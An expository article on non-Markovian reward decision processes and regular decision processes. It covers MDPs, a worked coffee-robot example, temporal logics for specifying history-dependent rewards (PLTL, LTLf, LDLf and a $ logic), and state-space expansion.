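# Non-Markovian reward decision processes and regular decision processes

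## Markov decision processes and rewards that depend on history

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting in an uncertain world. At each step the agent observes the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the world moves at random to a new state. The model is used in operations research, control theory and artificial intelligence, largely because there are good algorithms for finding the best way to act in it. Those algorithms assume that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. This is called the Markov assumption, after the mathematician Andrey Markov. Many tasks violate this assumption. For example, a robot should be rewarded for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier. Non-Markovian reward decision processes and regular decision processes extend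 the MDP to such tasks.

### The model and the Bellman equation

An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability Pr(s, a, t) of reaching state t after action a in state s, a reward R(s) for being in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. (Some authors attach the reward to the state and action together, which changes little.) Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey that first appeared in 1999, write the Markov assumption as an equality between two predictions:

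Pr(next state | current state, all earlier states) = Pr(next state | current state)

They also remark that the Markov property belongs to a model, not to the system itself. If a system's behaviour depends on its last two states, a model whose states are pairs of consecutive states is Markovian.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, a memoryless policy π, assigns one action to each state. Its value from a state is the expected sum of all rewards to come, where a reward n steps ahead counts only γⁿ of its face value. This keeps an infinite sum finite, and it also suits a process that may break down at any step with probability 1 − γ. The value of a memoryless policy satisfies

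Vπ(s) = R(s) + γ Σₜ Pr(s, π(s), t) Vπ(t)

and the value V of acting as well as possible satisfies the Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who introduced the method of dynamic programming in the 1950s:

V(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σₜ Pr(s, a, t) V(t)

The system has one equation and one unknown for each state. Value iteration, the most common way to solve it, starts from any guess for V, substitutes it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Once V is known, choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy. The naive alternative is to compare all deterministic memoryless policies, of which there are 2⁵⁰ with only 2 actions and 50 states.

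### Where dynamic programming uses the assumption

None of this explains why a policy that looks only at the current state can do as well as one that uses the entire history.

The lecture notes *MDPs, Markov policies, dynamic programming, comparison principle, principle of irrelevant information* show that, at each step of a problem with finitely many steps, the agent can choose the best action from the current state alone. The argument works backwards from the end. At the last step, the agent can no longer change what it has already earned, and the remaining payoff depends only on the current state and action, so the best action needs only the current state. One step earlier, the agent can still affect the payoff of that step and the expected payoff of the last one. Both depend only on the current state and action, the latter because the transition probabilities depend on nothing else. The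 best action therefore again needs only the current state, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

At every stage the argument leans on the assumption twice, once for the reward and once for the transitions. An equation that makes no such assumption shows what each contributes. Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, write the optimal value as a function of the whole history h:

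V(h) = maxₐ Σ Pr(s, r | h, a) · (r + γ V(hs))

The sum runs over the possible next states s and rewards r, and hs is the history h with s added at the end. This equation holds whether or not the process is Markovian, but it is nearly useless as it stands. It has one unknown for every history, there are infinitely many histories, and none recurs because each step makes the history longer. In an MDP, two histories that end in the same state have the same probabilities for everything that follows, and hence the same value, so the infinite system reduces to one equation per state. Dynamic programming needs the Markov assumption for this reduction. If the transitions are Markovian but the reward is not, two histories with the same last state can differ in value, and the system no longer reduces this way.

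The lecture *The Fundamental Theorem* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. For any policy, including one that depends on history, and any distribution over starting states, we can count how often the policy visits each state-action pair, discounting later visits. Some memoryless policy produces exactly the same counts. A policy's value is the sum of count times reward over all pairs, so the two policies have the same value. This last step fails when the reward is not a function of the state-action pair. For example, two robots may deliver coffee equally often but earn different rewards because one keeps delivering to people who never asked for it.

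### Rewards for behaviour

Researchers in AI planning ran into the problem of history-dependent rewards in the mid-1990s, when many of them were moving from classical planning, where a plan only has to reach a goal, to MDPs. An office robot has no final goal and has to keep answering requests as they arrive, fetching the mail and tidying a lab. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) observed that it is usually not hard to find states in which such a robot's movements are Markovian, but that rewards are harder. In their example, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone requested it first, perhaps within the last k steps. They wanted to reward responding to requests, responding within a time limit, and maintaining safety conditions.

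Deadlines and conditions that must be maintained cause the same problem. Boutilier and colleagues give the examples of having the workplace tidy as soon as possible after 9:00 and never leaving mail undelivered in the mailroom for more than ten minutes. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) adds a care robot that should ensure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, and the simple case of a goal that is rewarded only the first time the agent achieves it.

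A designer can repair such a model by hand by adding a clock or a flag for pending requests to the state, which makes the reward Markovian again. Boutilier and Puterman had already done this for simple requests in 1995. Bacchus and colleagues objected that a good augmentation takes considerable cleverness, particularly if it is to be small, and that size matters because solving an MDP takes more computation as the number of states grows. They proposed that the designer describe the rewarded behaviour in a temporal logic and have an algorithm construct the memory.

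Their formal model changes only the MDP's reward. A trace, or history, is the finite sequence of states so far, ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩. Some definitions include the actions, and a model can also record the last action as part of the state. A non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP) is an MDP with Markovian transitions whose reward is a function of the trace, so the agent receives R(⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩) at stage n.

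In a non-Markovian decision process (NMDP), the transitions may depend on the trace too. *Regular Decision Processes* (Brafman and De Giacomo, 2019) gives everyday examples. A car is more likely to skid if it has rained and the sun has not shone since, and even more likely if frost followed the rain. A person is more likely to catch mumps on a flight if she has never had it.

Policies have to change along with the model. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) distinguishes Markovian policies, which assign a distribution over actions to each state, from non-Markovian policies, which assign one to each sequence of states and actions that ends in a state. The search space is far larger for non-Markovian policies, because an MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies but infinitely many maps from traces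 to actions, most of which have no finite description. Brafman and De Giacomo point out that for NMDPs in general it is not even obvious that an optimal policy exists; bounded rewards guarantee only that the values of all policies have a least upper bound. An arbitrary reward function on traces also can't be written down as a list. A usable theory therefore has to restrict itself to dependence on the past that has a finite description, and regular decision processes (RDPs) are the NMDPs in which a finite automaton can track that dependence.

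### A coffee robot

A small example makes the loss from forgetting measurable. The robot's world has three base states, that is, states of the original model before any memory is added: I (idle), C (somebody has just requested coffee) and G (the robot has just delivered coffee). There are two actions, with the same effects in every base state:

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| wait | C with probability 0.2, otherwise I |
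| deliver | G with probability 0.5, otherwise I |

Arriving in G earns 10 if a request is outstanding, meaning that C has occurred and G has not occurred since. Otherwise it earns nothing. A second request while one is outstanding makes no difference. The robot starts in I with no request outstanding. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward at stage n is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ, as in the value formula of Bacchus and colleagues.

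The transitions are Markovian, but the reward is not, because the traces ⟨I, C, I, G⟩ and ⟨I, I, I, G⟩ end in the same two base states and only the first earns a reward.

Consider the memoryless policy that delivers in C and waits in I and G. Write x for the value to come from I and y for the value to come from C. After a delivery the robot waits in G just as it would in I, so the value to come from G is also x. Every delivery under this policy answers a request, which gives

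x = 0.9 · (0.2y + 0.8x)

y = 0.9 · (0.5 · (10 + x) + 0.5x) = 4.5 + 0.9x

The first equation simplifies to 0.28x = 0.18y. Substituting the second leaves 0.118x = 0.81, so x ≈ 6.86 and y ≈ 10.68.

Two actions and three base states give only eight deterministic memoryless policies. The same kind of calculation evaluates the remaining ones, provided it tracks whether a request is outstanding, even though the robot does not.

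| In I | In C | In G | Value from I |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | deliver | wait | 6.86 |
| wait | deliver | deliver | 6.10 |
| deliver | deliver | wait | 4.57 |
| deliver | wait | wait | 3.76 |
| wait | wait | either | 0 |
| deliver | either | deliver | 0 |

So 6.86 is the best that a deterministic policy on base states can do. Failed deliveries limit it. Half of the robot's delivery attempts from C fail and leave it in I with the request still outstanding. A robot that sees only the base state can't distinguish this from being in I with no request, so it waits for someone to ask again.

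Suppose the robot departs from its policy once, in I, and then returns to it. If a request is outstanding, delivering is worth 0.9 · (0.5 · 16.86 + 0.5 · 6.86) ≈ 10.68, well above the 6.86 for waiting. If no request is outstanding, delivering is worth 0.9 · 6.86 ≈ 6.18, which is worse than waiting. Because the value of delivering in I depends on whether a request is outstanding, no single number can represent it in a Bellman equation.

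Randomising helps the robot here, although it gains nothing in a finite MDP, where some deterministic memoryless policy is always optimal. A robot that delivers in C, waits in G, and in I delivers with probability 0.22 and otherwise waits gets about 7.42 from the start. It makes some pointless trips, but it also retries some failed deliveries by chance. Remembering a fixed number of recent states would not remove the problem entirely either, because a request can stay outstanding for any number of steps. The robot lacks one bit of information, whether a request is outstanding, and adding that bit to the state makes the reward Markovian.

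### Automata, hidden states and learning

The tools for such bits come from automata theory. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, one of which is the start state and some of which are accepting. It reads a string symbol by symbol, and its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. A set of strings is a regular language if some DFA accepts exactly those strings. Regular expressions describe the same class of sets.

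For the coffee robot, the automaton needs only two states, "none" and "outstanding". The symbol C leads to "outstanding", G leads to "none", and I changes nothing. With "outstanding" as the accepting state, the DFA accepts exactly the traces after which a request is pending, so this set of traces is regular. Brafman and De Giacomo give an example of a reward that is not regular, which the robot receives if the number of cups it has served equals the number of requests. Checking this requires a counter with no upper limit, which a finite automaton does not have.

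A Mealy machine is a finite automaton that produces an output at each transition instead of accepting or rejecting. If the two-state automaton outputs 10 when it reads G in "outstanding" and 0 at every other transition, it computes the robot's reward function. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) uses Mealy machines this way and treats an MDP together with such a machine as an NMRDP.

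History also matters in a partially observable MDP (POMDP), but for a different reason. The state is Markovian but hidden, and the agent receives only observations whose probabilities depend on the state. For example, the office robot of Boutilier and colleagues has a mail sensor that, in the mailroom, reports mail 92% of the time when there is some and 5% of the time when there is none. The agent can maintain a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP. But there are infinitely many beliefs, and finding an optimal policy over an infinite horizon is undecidable in general. The coffee robot's missing bit is also a hidden state, but it is much easier to handle because the trace determines it with certainty.

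All of this assumes that the agent knows the model. In reinforcement learning it does not, and has to find a good policy from experience. The sample complexity of a learning method is the amount of experience, in steps or episodes, that it needs to find a policy of a stated quality. The usual requirement is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is within ε of optimal. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a learner for the coffee robot has at most a 5% chance of producing a policy whose value is more than 0.5 below the best achievable. Ronca and De Giacomo consider learning feasible if the number of steps, including computation steps, is polynomial in 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and a list of parameters that describe the process. When policies depend on history, their definition also requires the policy to be near-optimal after every history, not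 just from every state.

Regret counts the reward lost to mistakes during learning, which a PAC guarantee of this kind does not. It is the difference between the total reward an optimal policy would collect in expectation over a number of steps and the total the learner collects over the same steps. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

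## Temporal logics for stating which histories earn reward

A designer can't list infinitely many traces, so a finite description of the reward has to cover sets of them. Temporal logics are languages for describing such sets. A temporal formula is true or false of a sequence of states, rather than of a single state as in propositional logic.

Bacchus and colleagues specify the reward with finitely many reward formulas φ₁, …, φₘ, each with a real number rᵢ attached. At every stage the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the trace so far:

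R(⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩) = Σ { rᵢ : φᵢ is true of ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ }

A formula without temporal operators depends only on the last state, so Markovian rewards are a special case. Adding up the numbers attached to the formulas that hold loses little generality. If a tidy lab is worth 5 and an empty mailbox 3, but the two together are worth only 6, a third formula for the combination, worth −2, corrects the sum. The scheme cannot express rewards with infinitely many values, such as one equal to the number of deliveries so far, because m formulas can produce at most 2ᵐ different sums.

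### Past linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought to computer science in 1977, looks forward from the present with operators such as "next" and "until". In most settings an agent should earn a reward for what has already happened, so Bacchus and colleagues reversed these operators to look back at the past, which gives past linear temporal logic (PLTL).

Each state assigns true or false to a finite set of basic propositions. In the coffee world, let C and G each be true in the base state of the same name and false elsewhere. Write T for a trace ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ and T(i) for its initial part ⟨s₀, …, sᵢ⟩. Then:

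- a basic proposition is true of T if it is true in the last state, sₙ
- ¬f ("not f") and f ∧ g ("f and g") have their usual meanings
- ⊖f ("previously f") is true of T if n > 0 and f is true of T(n − 1)
- f S g ("f since g") is true of T if g is true of T(i) for some i ≤ n, and f is true of T(j) for every later j up to n
- ◆f ("once f") is true of T if f is true of T(i) for some i ≤ n
- ■f ("always f so far") is true of T if f is true of T(i) for every i ≤ n

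*Representing Rewards with PLTL* (Thiébaux, 2006) defines the last two operators as abbreviations. ◆f stands for ⊤ S f, where ⊤ is always true, and ■f stands for ¬◆¬f.

No state precedes s₀, so ⊖f is false there for every f. The designer can therefore identify the first state with ¬⊖⊤, which is true only there. Putting n copies of ⊖ in front gives a formula that is true only at stage n. *Representing Rewards with PLTL* prints this formula with ⊥, which is always false, in place of ⊤. That must be a slip, because ¬⊖⊥ is true everywhere and the agent would then earn the reward at every stage from n onwards.

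In PLTL the coffee robot's missing bit, whether a request is outstanding, is simply ¬G S C. The whole reward function is one formula with 10 attached:

G ∧ ⊖(¬G S C)

The ⊖ is needed because the request must have been outstanding one step before delivery. At delivery itself G is true, so ¬G S C is false unless a new request arrives in that same state.

Although "since" can reach arbitrarily far back, an agent can track it one step at a time. The formula f S g is true now if and only if g is true now, or f is true now and f S g was true one step ago. Regression, which rewrites a past formula into a condition on the previous stage, relies on this equivalence.

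### A catalogue of rewarded behaviours

In classical planning it is clear what it means to achieve a goal, because the plan ends there. In a process that goes on indefinitely it is not. Should the agent earn the reward once, or at every later stage, or each time it achieves the goal again? Bacchus and colleagues wrote out formulas for the common readings. To compare them, consider this trace of the coffee robot, which begins with a delivery that nobody asked for:

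| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base state | I | G | C | I | G | G | I | C | G |

In the next table, ◆ₖf means that f was true at one or more of the k stages before the present one.

| The robot earns a reward for | Formula | Stages with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| every delivery | G | 1, 4, 5, 8 |
| the first delivery only | G ∧ ¬⊖◆G | 1 |
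| every stage from the first delivery on | ◆G | 1 to 8 |
| a delivery with none in the 2 stages before | G ∧ ¬◆₂G | 1, 4, 8 |
| every delivery after a request | G ∧ ◆C | 4, 5, 8 |
| the first delivery after a request | G ∧ ⊖(¬G S C) | 4, 8 |
| a delivery one step after a request | G ∧ ⊖C | 8 |
| every delivery within 3 steps of a request | G ∧ ◆₃C | 4, 5, 8 |
| the first delivery after a request, if within 3 steps | G ∧ ◆₃C ∧ ⊖(¬G S C) | 4, 8 |

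These differences change what the robot should do. With the plain formula G, it does best to spend as much time as possible in states where G holds, which Bacchus and colleagues point out is often not what a designer means by a goal. The formula G ∧ ◆C is not much better for a coffee robot, since after the first request it can keep delivering forever and earn the reward each time.

The formula for "at most once every k stages", G ∧ ¬◆ₖG, is stricter than that description suggests, because a delivery that comes too soon earns nothing and also restarts the count. A robot that delivers at every stage therefore earns exactly one reward. *Representing Rewards with PLTL* uses a slightly different formula, which requires G to have been false at each of the last k stages. That version gives no reward before stage k, because there are too few earlier stages, so with k = 2 the robot would get nothing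 at stage 1. The 1996 catalogue also includes a more lenient alternative, G ∧ ◆ₖ¬G, which permits up to k rewards in a row before the robot has to leave G.

Rewarding faster deliveries more takes several formulas. Suppose G ∧ ⊖C earns 5, G ∧ ◆₂C earns 3 and G ∧ ◆₃C earns 2. A delivery one step after the request makes all three true and earns 10, a delivery after two steps earns 5, and a delivery after three steps earns 2. On the trace above, the robot therefore earns 5 at stage 4, 2 at stage 5 and 10 at stage 8. The 2 at stage 5 is for a second delivery on the same request, and adding ⊖(¬G S C) as a conjunct to each formula removes it. A single formula can also reward a sequence. For example, ⊖²mail ∧ ⊖coffee ∧ tidy rewards a robot that fetches the mail, delivers coffee at the next stage and tidies the lab at the one after.

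Bacchus and colleagues claimed only that PLTL could capture a large and useful class of rewards, not every interesting one. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) describes an action's effects with a decision tree that can test PLTL formulas as well as properties of the current state, so transitions, like rewards, can depend on history.

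### A future logic with a symbol for reward

People often state rewards as promises, such as "if you do this, you will get that". *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney, 2013; first appeared in 2002) proposed a logic in which the designer writes rewards this way. It has the forward-looking operators ○f ("f at the next stage"), □f ("f from now on") and f W g ("f until g, if g ever happens"), and the symbol $, which means "the agent receives the reward now".

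The formula □(G → $) rewards every delivery. To reward only the first one, we write ¬G W (G ∧ $), which means that there is no delivery until one that comes with a reward. The coffee robot's reward becomes

□(C → ○(¬G W (G ∧ $)))

The formula means that after every request, the first delivery from the next stage on comes with a reward. On the trace above, it gives rewards at stages 4 and 8, as the PLTL formula does. All the examples that Thiébaux and colleagues take from the 1996 catalogue have natural counterparts in the new logic.

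The meaning of $ is harder to define than anything in PLTL. Whether G is true can be read off the current state, but whether $ is true depends on which traces earn the reward, and the formula is supposed to determine exactly that. Thiébaux and colleagues break the circle in two steps. They first pick an arbitrary set B of finite traces and treat $ as true at a stage if the trace up to that stage belongs to B. Every formula then has a definite truth value on every sequence of states. Next they collect all the sets B that make the formula f true on every possible sequence, whatever happens in the world, and take their intersection:

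B_f = the set of traces that belong to every B that makes f true on all sequences

The agent earns the reward on the traces in B_f. Thiébaux and colleagues call this semantics "stingy" because it rewards a trace only if f can't be true otherwise. Without the intersection, □(G → $) would not determine which traces earn the reward, since rewarding the robot at every stage also makes the formula true.

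The intersection works well only if "the least reward that makes f true" has a clear meaning, so the logic has no way to write "no reward now" and no operator for "eventually". Leaving out "no reward now" ensures that adding traces to B never makes a true formula false. If "eventually" were allowed, a formula requiring a reward eventually would be true under infinitely many sets B, with the reward at stage 5, or 6, or 7, and so on. No trace belongs to all of these sets, so their intersection would be empty and the agent would never earn anything.

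Two kinds of bad formula remain. Thiébaux and colleagues call the first kind reward-unstable. An example is ○G → $, which gives a reward now if the robot is going to deliver at the next stage, so nobody can know at the present stage whether the agent has earned it. They call the second kind reward-indeterminate. An example is □(G → $) ∨ □(¬G → $), where ∨ means "or". It requires a reward either for all deliveries or for all stages without one, without specifying which. Since no trace can end both with a delivery and without one, the intersection is again empty, and the formula is false under the reward that it supposedly describes.

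Formulas with neither defect are reward-normal, and the method is meant only for these. Reward-normality is decidable, but Thiébaux and colleagues show that deciding it is, in the worst case, at least as hard as deciding whether a formula of the logic is valid, so there is unlikely to be a simple syntactic test. For example, ○G → $ is not reward-normal, but replacing G with ○⊤ gives ○○⊤ → $, which is equivalent to $ and is reward-normal. They identify a large class of formulas that are reward-normal by construction, and their planner reports an error if it finds that no reward could make the formula true. They think that common-sense precautions, such as not making a reward depend explicitly on the future, are enough in routine cases. These precautions are unnecessary in PLTL because its formulas can't refer to the future.

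### LTLf and LDLf

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, wanted a forward-looking language without a special symbol. They start from LTLf, which is ordinary LTL on traces that come to an end. The agent treats the trace so far as if it were complete and earns rᵢ if φᵢ is true of it, read from the first state. In LTLf ○f means that there is a next state and f is true there, f U g means that f holds until g, which must happen, ◇f means that f is true now or later, and "last" is true only in the final state. The coffee robot's reward is then

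◇(C ∧ ○(¬G U (G ∧ last)))

The agent evaluates the formula afresh at every stage. Brafman and colleagues give □(request → ◇coffee) as the formula for serving every request eventually. It is true at stage n exactly when no request is outstanding. On the trace above, the robot would earn this reward at stages 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and a robot that never received a request would earn it at every stage. This suits a condition that the robot should maintain, but a designer who wants to reward deliveries needs "last" to tie the reward to the moment of delivery.

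Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2013, adds regular expressions. A path expression ρ describes a stretch of the trace. The simplest kind is a propositional formula, which matches one step in a state where it is true. From there, ρ₁; ρ₂ means one stretch followed by another, ρ₁ + ρ₂ means a choice between them, ρ∗ means any number of repetitions, including none, and f? checks that f is true without moving forward. The formula ⟨ρ⟩f is true at a point if some stretch that matches ρ leads from there to a point where f is true, and [ρ]f is true if every such stretch does. The formula "end" is true once the trace has run out, so ⟨ρ⟩end means that ρ matches the whole trace. For the coffee robot we get

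⟨true∗; C; (¬G)∗; G⟩end

This matches any beginning, then a request, then any number of stages without a delivery, and then a delivery at the last stage.

Brafman and colleagues use a physician to illustrate how compact such formulas can be. She should check a patient (a) and then update the patient's record (b), over and over. From time to time, and always at the end, she should upload the updated records to a server (c). In LDLf this is

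⟨((a; b)∗; c)∗⟩end

Their LTLf version needs five conditions, all of which must hold:

- ¬b W a
- □(b → ○(¬b W a))
- □((c ∧ ○true) → ◇c)
- □(a → ○b)
- □(b → ○(c ∨ a))

The first two conditions prevent her from updating a record without having checked a patient since the last update. The fourth requires an update to follow each check, and the fifth requires an upload or another check to follow each update. The third adds nothing, because ◇c is already true whenever c is. The two versions agree only if exactly one of a, b and c is true at each step. For example, a single step in which she does none of these things satisfies all five conditions but doesn't match the LDLf formula. Brafman and colleagues say that the LTLf version can become much more complex if a, b and c overlap.

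LDLf can also express small programs. "While φ do ρ" abbreviates (φ?; ρ)∗; ¬φ?, and "if" has a similar definition. A designer can therefore reward a building controller that, whenever it is hot, turns on the air conditioning if it is off and leaves it on otherwise.

### What each logic can express

All of these logics describe only regular properties of traces, those that a finite automaton can check. LDLf expresses every regular property. PLTL and LTLf express exactly the star-free properties, a proper subset that can be built from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, but not repetition. A property written with a star can still be star-free. For example, true∗, which matches any trace, is star-free because it is the complement of the empty set.

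Suppose that a designer wants to reward the robot whenever it has made an even number of deliveries. A two-state automaton that switches at each delivery can keep track of this, and LDLf can express it:

⟨((¬G)∗; G; (¬G)∗; G)∗; (¬G)∗⟩end

No PLTL formula can express "an even number of deliveries". On traces where the robot delivers at every stage, all the states are the same and only the length varies. As such a trace gets longer, the truth value of "an even number of deliveries" changes at every stage, but the truth value of any PLTL formula eventually stops changing. The proof is by induction on the formula. Basic propositions never change value on these traces. If the values of f and g settle, so do those of ¬f, f ∧ g, and ⊖f, which has the value f had one stage earlier. For f S g, if g settles on true, so does f S g. If g settles on false, then f S g settles on false if f does, and keeps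 its previous value once f settles on true. LTLf has the same expressive power as PLTL, so it can't express the property either.

This also shows when the physician's LTLf formula becomes impossible to write rather than just long. If a log records both checks and updates as "busy", the LDLf formula requires an even number of busy steps before each upload, which no LTLf formula can express. The extreme case that Brafman and colleagues mention, in which a, b and c are all "true", is not an example of this, because the LDLf formula then matches every trace, which LTLf can also express.

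Thiébaux and colleagues left open whether formulas of the $ logic describe the same behaviours as PLTL. Brafman and colleagues report that John Slaney and Charles Gretton have found that a large fragment of the logic has exactly the power of the star-free expressions, that every reward-normal formula describes a regular property, and that a variant Gretton introduced in 2014 expresses all the regular properties.

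| Logic | First delivery after a request | Expressive power |
|---|---|---|
| PLTL | G ∧ ⊖(¬G S C) | star-free |
| $ logic, reward-normal formulas | □(C → ○(¬G W (G ∧ $))) | within the regular properties |
| LTLf | ◇(C ∧ ○(¬G U (G ∧ last))) | star-free |
| LDLf | ⟨true∗; C; (¬G)∗; G⟩end | all regular properties |

*Representing Rewards with PLTL* leaves open how severe the star-free limit is for planning. Nothing in the 1996 catalogue goes beyond that limit. A designer who needs to count deliveries modulo 2 can add a parity bit to the state by hand, although the logic was meant to spare designers this kind of work. Convenience is probably a stronger argument for LDLf than its extra expressive power. Many tasks are naturally described as procedures, and a regular expression is close to how a person would write a procedure down.

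### Looking back or looking forward

The remaining disagreement is about whether people find it easier to specify rewards by describing the past or the future. Thiébaux and colleagues think that it depends on the reward. It is natural to refer to the past when giving children a strawberry dessert because they have been good all day, and to the future when telling them that they may watch a movie if they tidy their room. The past style guarantees that no reward depends on what has yet to happen, while in the $ logic the designer must ensure this. However, Thiébaux and colleagues think the $ logic might be extended to promises that leave open which reward is given or when, such as a dessert or a movie some time next week.

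Brafman and colleagues prefer future logics because researchers who verify hardware and software mostly write their specifications in them and find them more natural, particularly for complicated properties. They accept this argument for LTLf and LDLf but not for the $ logic, which they say is rarely used elsewhere and has more complicated semantics.

The published formulas suggest that even experts make mistakes when writing one-line formulas in either style. The PLTL formula for stage n, for example, has ⊥ where ⊤ should be. When Brafman and colleagues translated the 1996 catalogue into LDLf, they rendered "the first g after c" as ⟨true∗; c; ¬g; ¬g∗; g⟩end, which requires at least one step without g in between. A robot that answers a request immediately would earn nothing for it, so on the trace above it would be rewarded at stage 4 but not at stage 8. Their formula for "at most once every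 k steps" describes the whole trace from the beginning, so after two deliveries too close together the robot could never earn that reward again, whereas with the PLTL formula it only has to wait. None of these papers compares how accurately people write in the two styles.

The choice of style would matter less if formulas could be translated automatically from one to the other, but this is difficult. Thiébaux and colleagues saw little hope of a practical translation between PLTL and the $ logic. Brafman and colleagues translate PLTL to LTLf by reversing the trace and replacing each past operator with its mirror image, so that G ∧ ⊖(¬G S C) becomes G ∧ ○(¬G U C), read from the latest state backwards. An automaton can be reversed in the same way, which is enough for a planner but does not give the designer a readable future formula for the trace in its original order.

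In 2020 De Giacomo and colleagues returned to past-time logic with pure-past versions of LTLf and LDLf, whose formulas are evaluated backwards from the end of the trace. Each has the same expressive power as its forward-looking counterpart, and in the worst case its automata are exponentially smaller. But converting a formula from one direction to the other takes a lot of computation, so a designer who wants the smaller automata has to write the formula in a pure-past logic from the start.

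### Finite and infinite traces

Ordinary LTL describes infinite sequences, but the reward an agent receives at stage n can depend only on the states up to stage n. A logic on finite traces is the natural choice because every formula already has a truth value at that stage.

On an infinite trace, □◇G means that the robot delivers infinitely often. A finite trace cannot determine whether this is true, because a robot that has delivered a thousand times may stop, and one that has done nothing so far may start later. There is therefore no point at which the robot has earned the reward. On a finite trace, however, □◇G is true exactly when G is true in the last state, so as a reward formula it is equivalent to G.

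Conditions such as □◇G on infinite traces are suitable for judging a policy by its behaviour in the limit, for example by the probability that the condition holds. Delay then doesn't affect whether the condition holds, although it would reduce a discounted reward. A robot that delivers at stages 10, 20, 30 and so on satisfies □◇G, and so does one that does nothing before stage 1000 and then delivers every ten stages. If each delivery earns 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the first robot's discounted total is about 5.35 and the second's is practically zero.

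Some formulas about infinite traces can still be used to specify rewards. For example, ◇G is true once the robot has delivered, whatever happens afterwards. LTL formulas like this, which can be confirmed after finitely many steps whenever they are true, are called co-safe. Robotics researchers have used them to specify desirable traces of an MDP, and Brafman and colleagues note that LDLf can express every co-safe LTL formula.

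They also consider tasks that end and that the designer wants to judge only once, as a whole. To model these, they add an action "stop" and a proposition "done" that becomes true when the agent stops. They allow no actions after that and add "done" to every reward formula. The agent then gets no credit for formulas that were true only earlier, so it has to make as many as possible true when it stops. With □(request → ◇coffee), for instance, the robot no longer collects a reward at every stage where no request is outstanding. It earns the reward once, if it stops at such a stage.

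## Expanding the state space to make the reward Markovian

Value iteration doesn't work directly on an NMRDP because the reward depends on the trace. In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues published an algorithm that turns an NMRDP into an expanded MDP. Each expanded state pairs a base state with a label that records the part of the past needed to evaluate the reward formulas. Any standard method can then solve the expanded MDP, and the solution gives an optimal policy for the NMRDP.

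The crudest label is the whole trace. The coffee robot can move from any of its three base states to any of the three, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible traces ten steps after it starts in I, and every further step triples the number. But the robot's reward depends on only one bit of information about the trace. It is therefore easy to make the reward Markovian but hard to do so with few states.

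### What an expansion is

The expanded MDP has the same actions as the NMRDP. Two maps connect the models. The map τ takes each expanded state to its base state, and the map σ takes each base state s to the expanded state in which a process that starts in s begins. The expanded MDP is an expansion of the NMRDP if three conditions hold:

1. τ(σ(s)) = s for every base state s.
2. If some action can lead from s to s′, and τ(e) = s, then there is exactly one expanded state e′ with τ(e′) = s′ such that Pr(e, a, e′) = Pr(s, a, s′) for every action a.
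3. If ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ and ⟨e₀, …, eₙ⟩ are feasible traces with τ(eᵢ) = sᵢ for every i, and e₀ = σ(s₀), then R(⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩) = R′(eₙ), where R′ is the reward function of the expanded MDP.

A trace is feasible if every step in it has a positive probability under some action. The second condition rules out any transitions other than those it specifies. The probabilities of moving from s under action a add up to 1, and the condition assigns each of them to one expanded state, so the probability of moving to any other expanded state is 0.

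The 1996 wording also lets e′ vary with the action. Thiébaux and colleagues require the same e′ for all actions, as above. The stricter version is safer because a trace here lists only states, so if e′ depended on the action, the trace would not always determine the expanded state.

The third condition would be wrong without the map σ. In the coffee world, I has two expanded states, one with a request outstanding and one without. A robot that starts in I and delivers produces the trace ⟨I, G⟩, which has reward 0. If the expanded trace could begin in the state with a request outstanding, the same base trace would have reward 10. The condition therefore compares rewards only on expanded traces that begin with an empty past.

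### Why an optimal policy carries over

Take any memoryless policy π′ for the expanded MDP. It yields a history-dependent policy π for the NMRDP. After the trace ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩, find the matching expanded trace ⟨e₀, …, eₙ⟩ that begins in σ(s₀), and take the action π′(eₙ). Bacchus and colleagues state that the two policies have the same value,

Vπ(s₀) = Vπ′(σ(s₀))

and leave out the proof, which is short. The matching trace has to begin in σ(s₀), and the second condition supplies exactly one continuation for each further base state, so every feasible trace has exactly one match. Along the two traces the policies choose the same actions, and each step has the same probability in both models. The whole traces are therefore equally likely:

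Pr(s₀, π(⟨s₀⟩), s₁) · … · Pr(sₙ₋₁, π(⟨s₀, …, sₙ₋₁⟩), sₙ) = Pr(e₀, π′(e₀), e₁) · … · Pr(eₙ₋₁, π′(eₙ₋₁), eₙ)

They also earn the same reward at stage n, by the third condition. The expected reward at stage n is the sum of probability times reward over all traces of that length. It is therefore the same in both models at every stage, and so is the discounted sum of these expected rewards.

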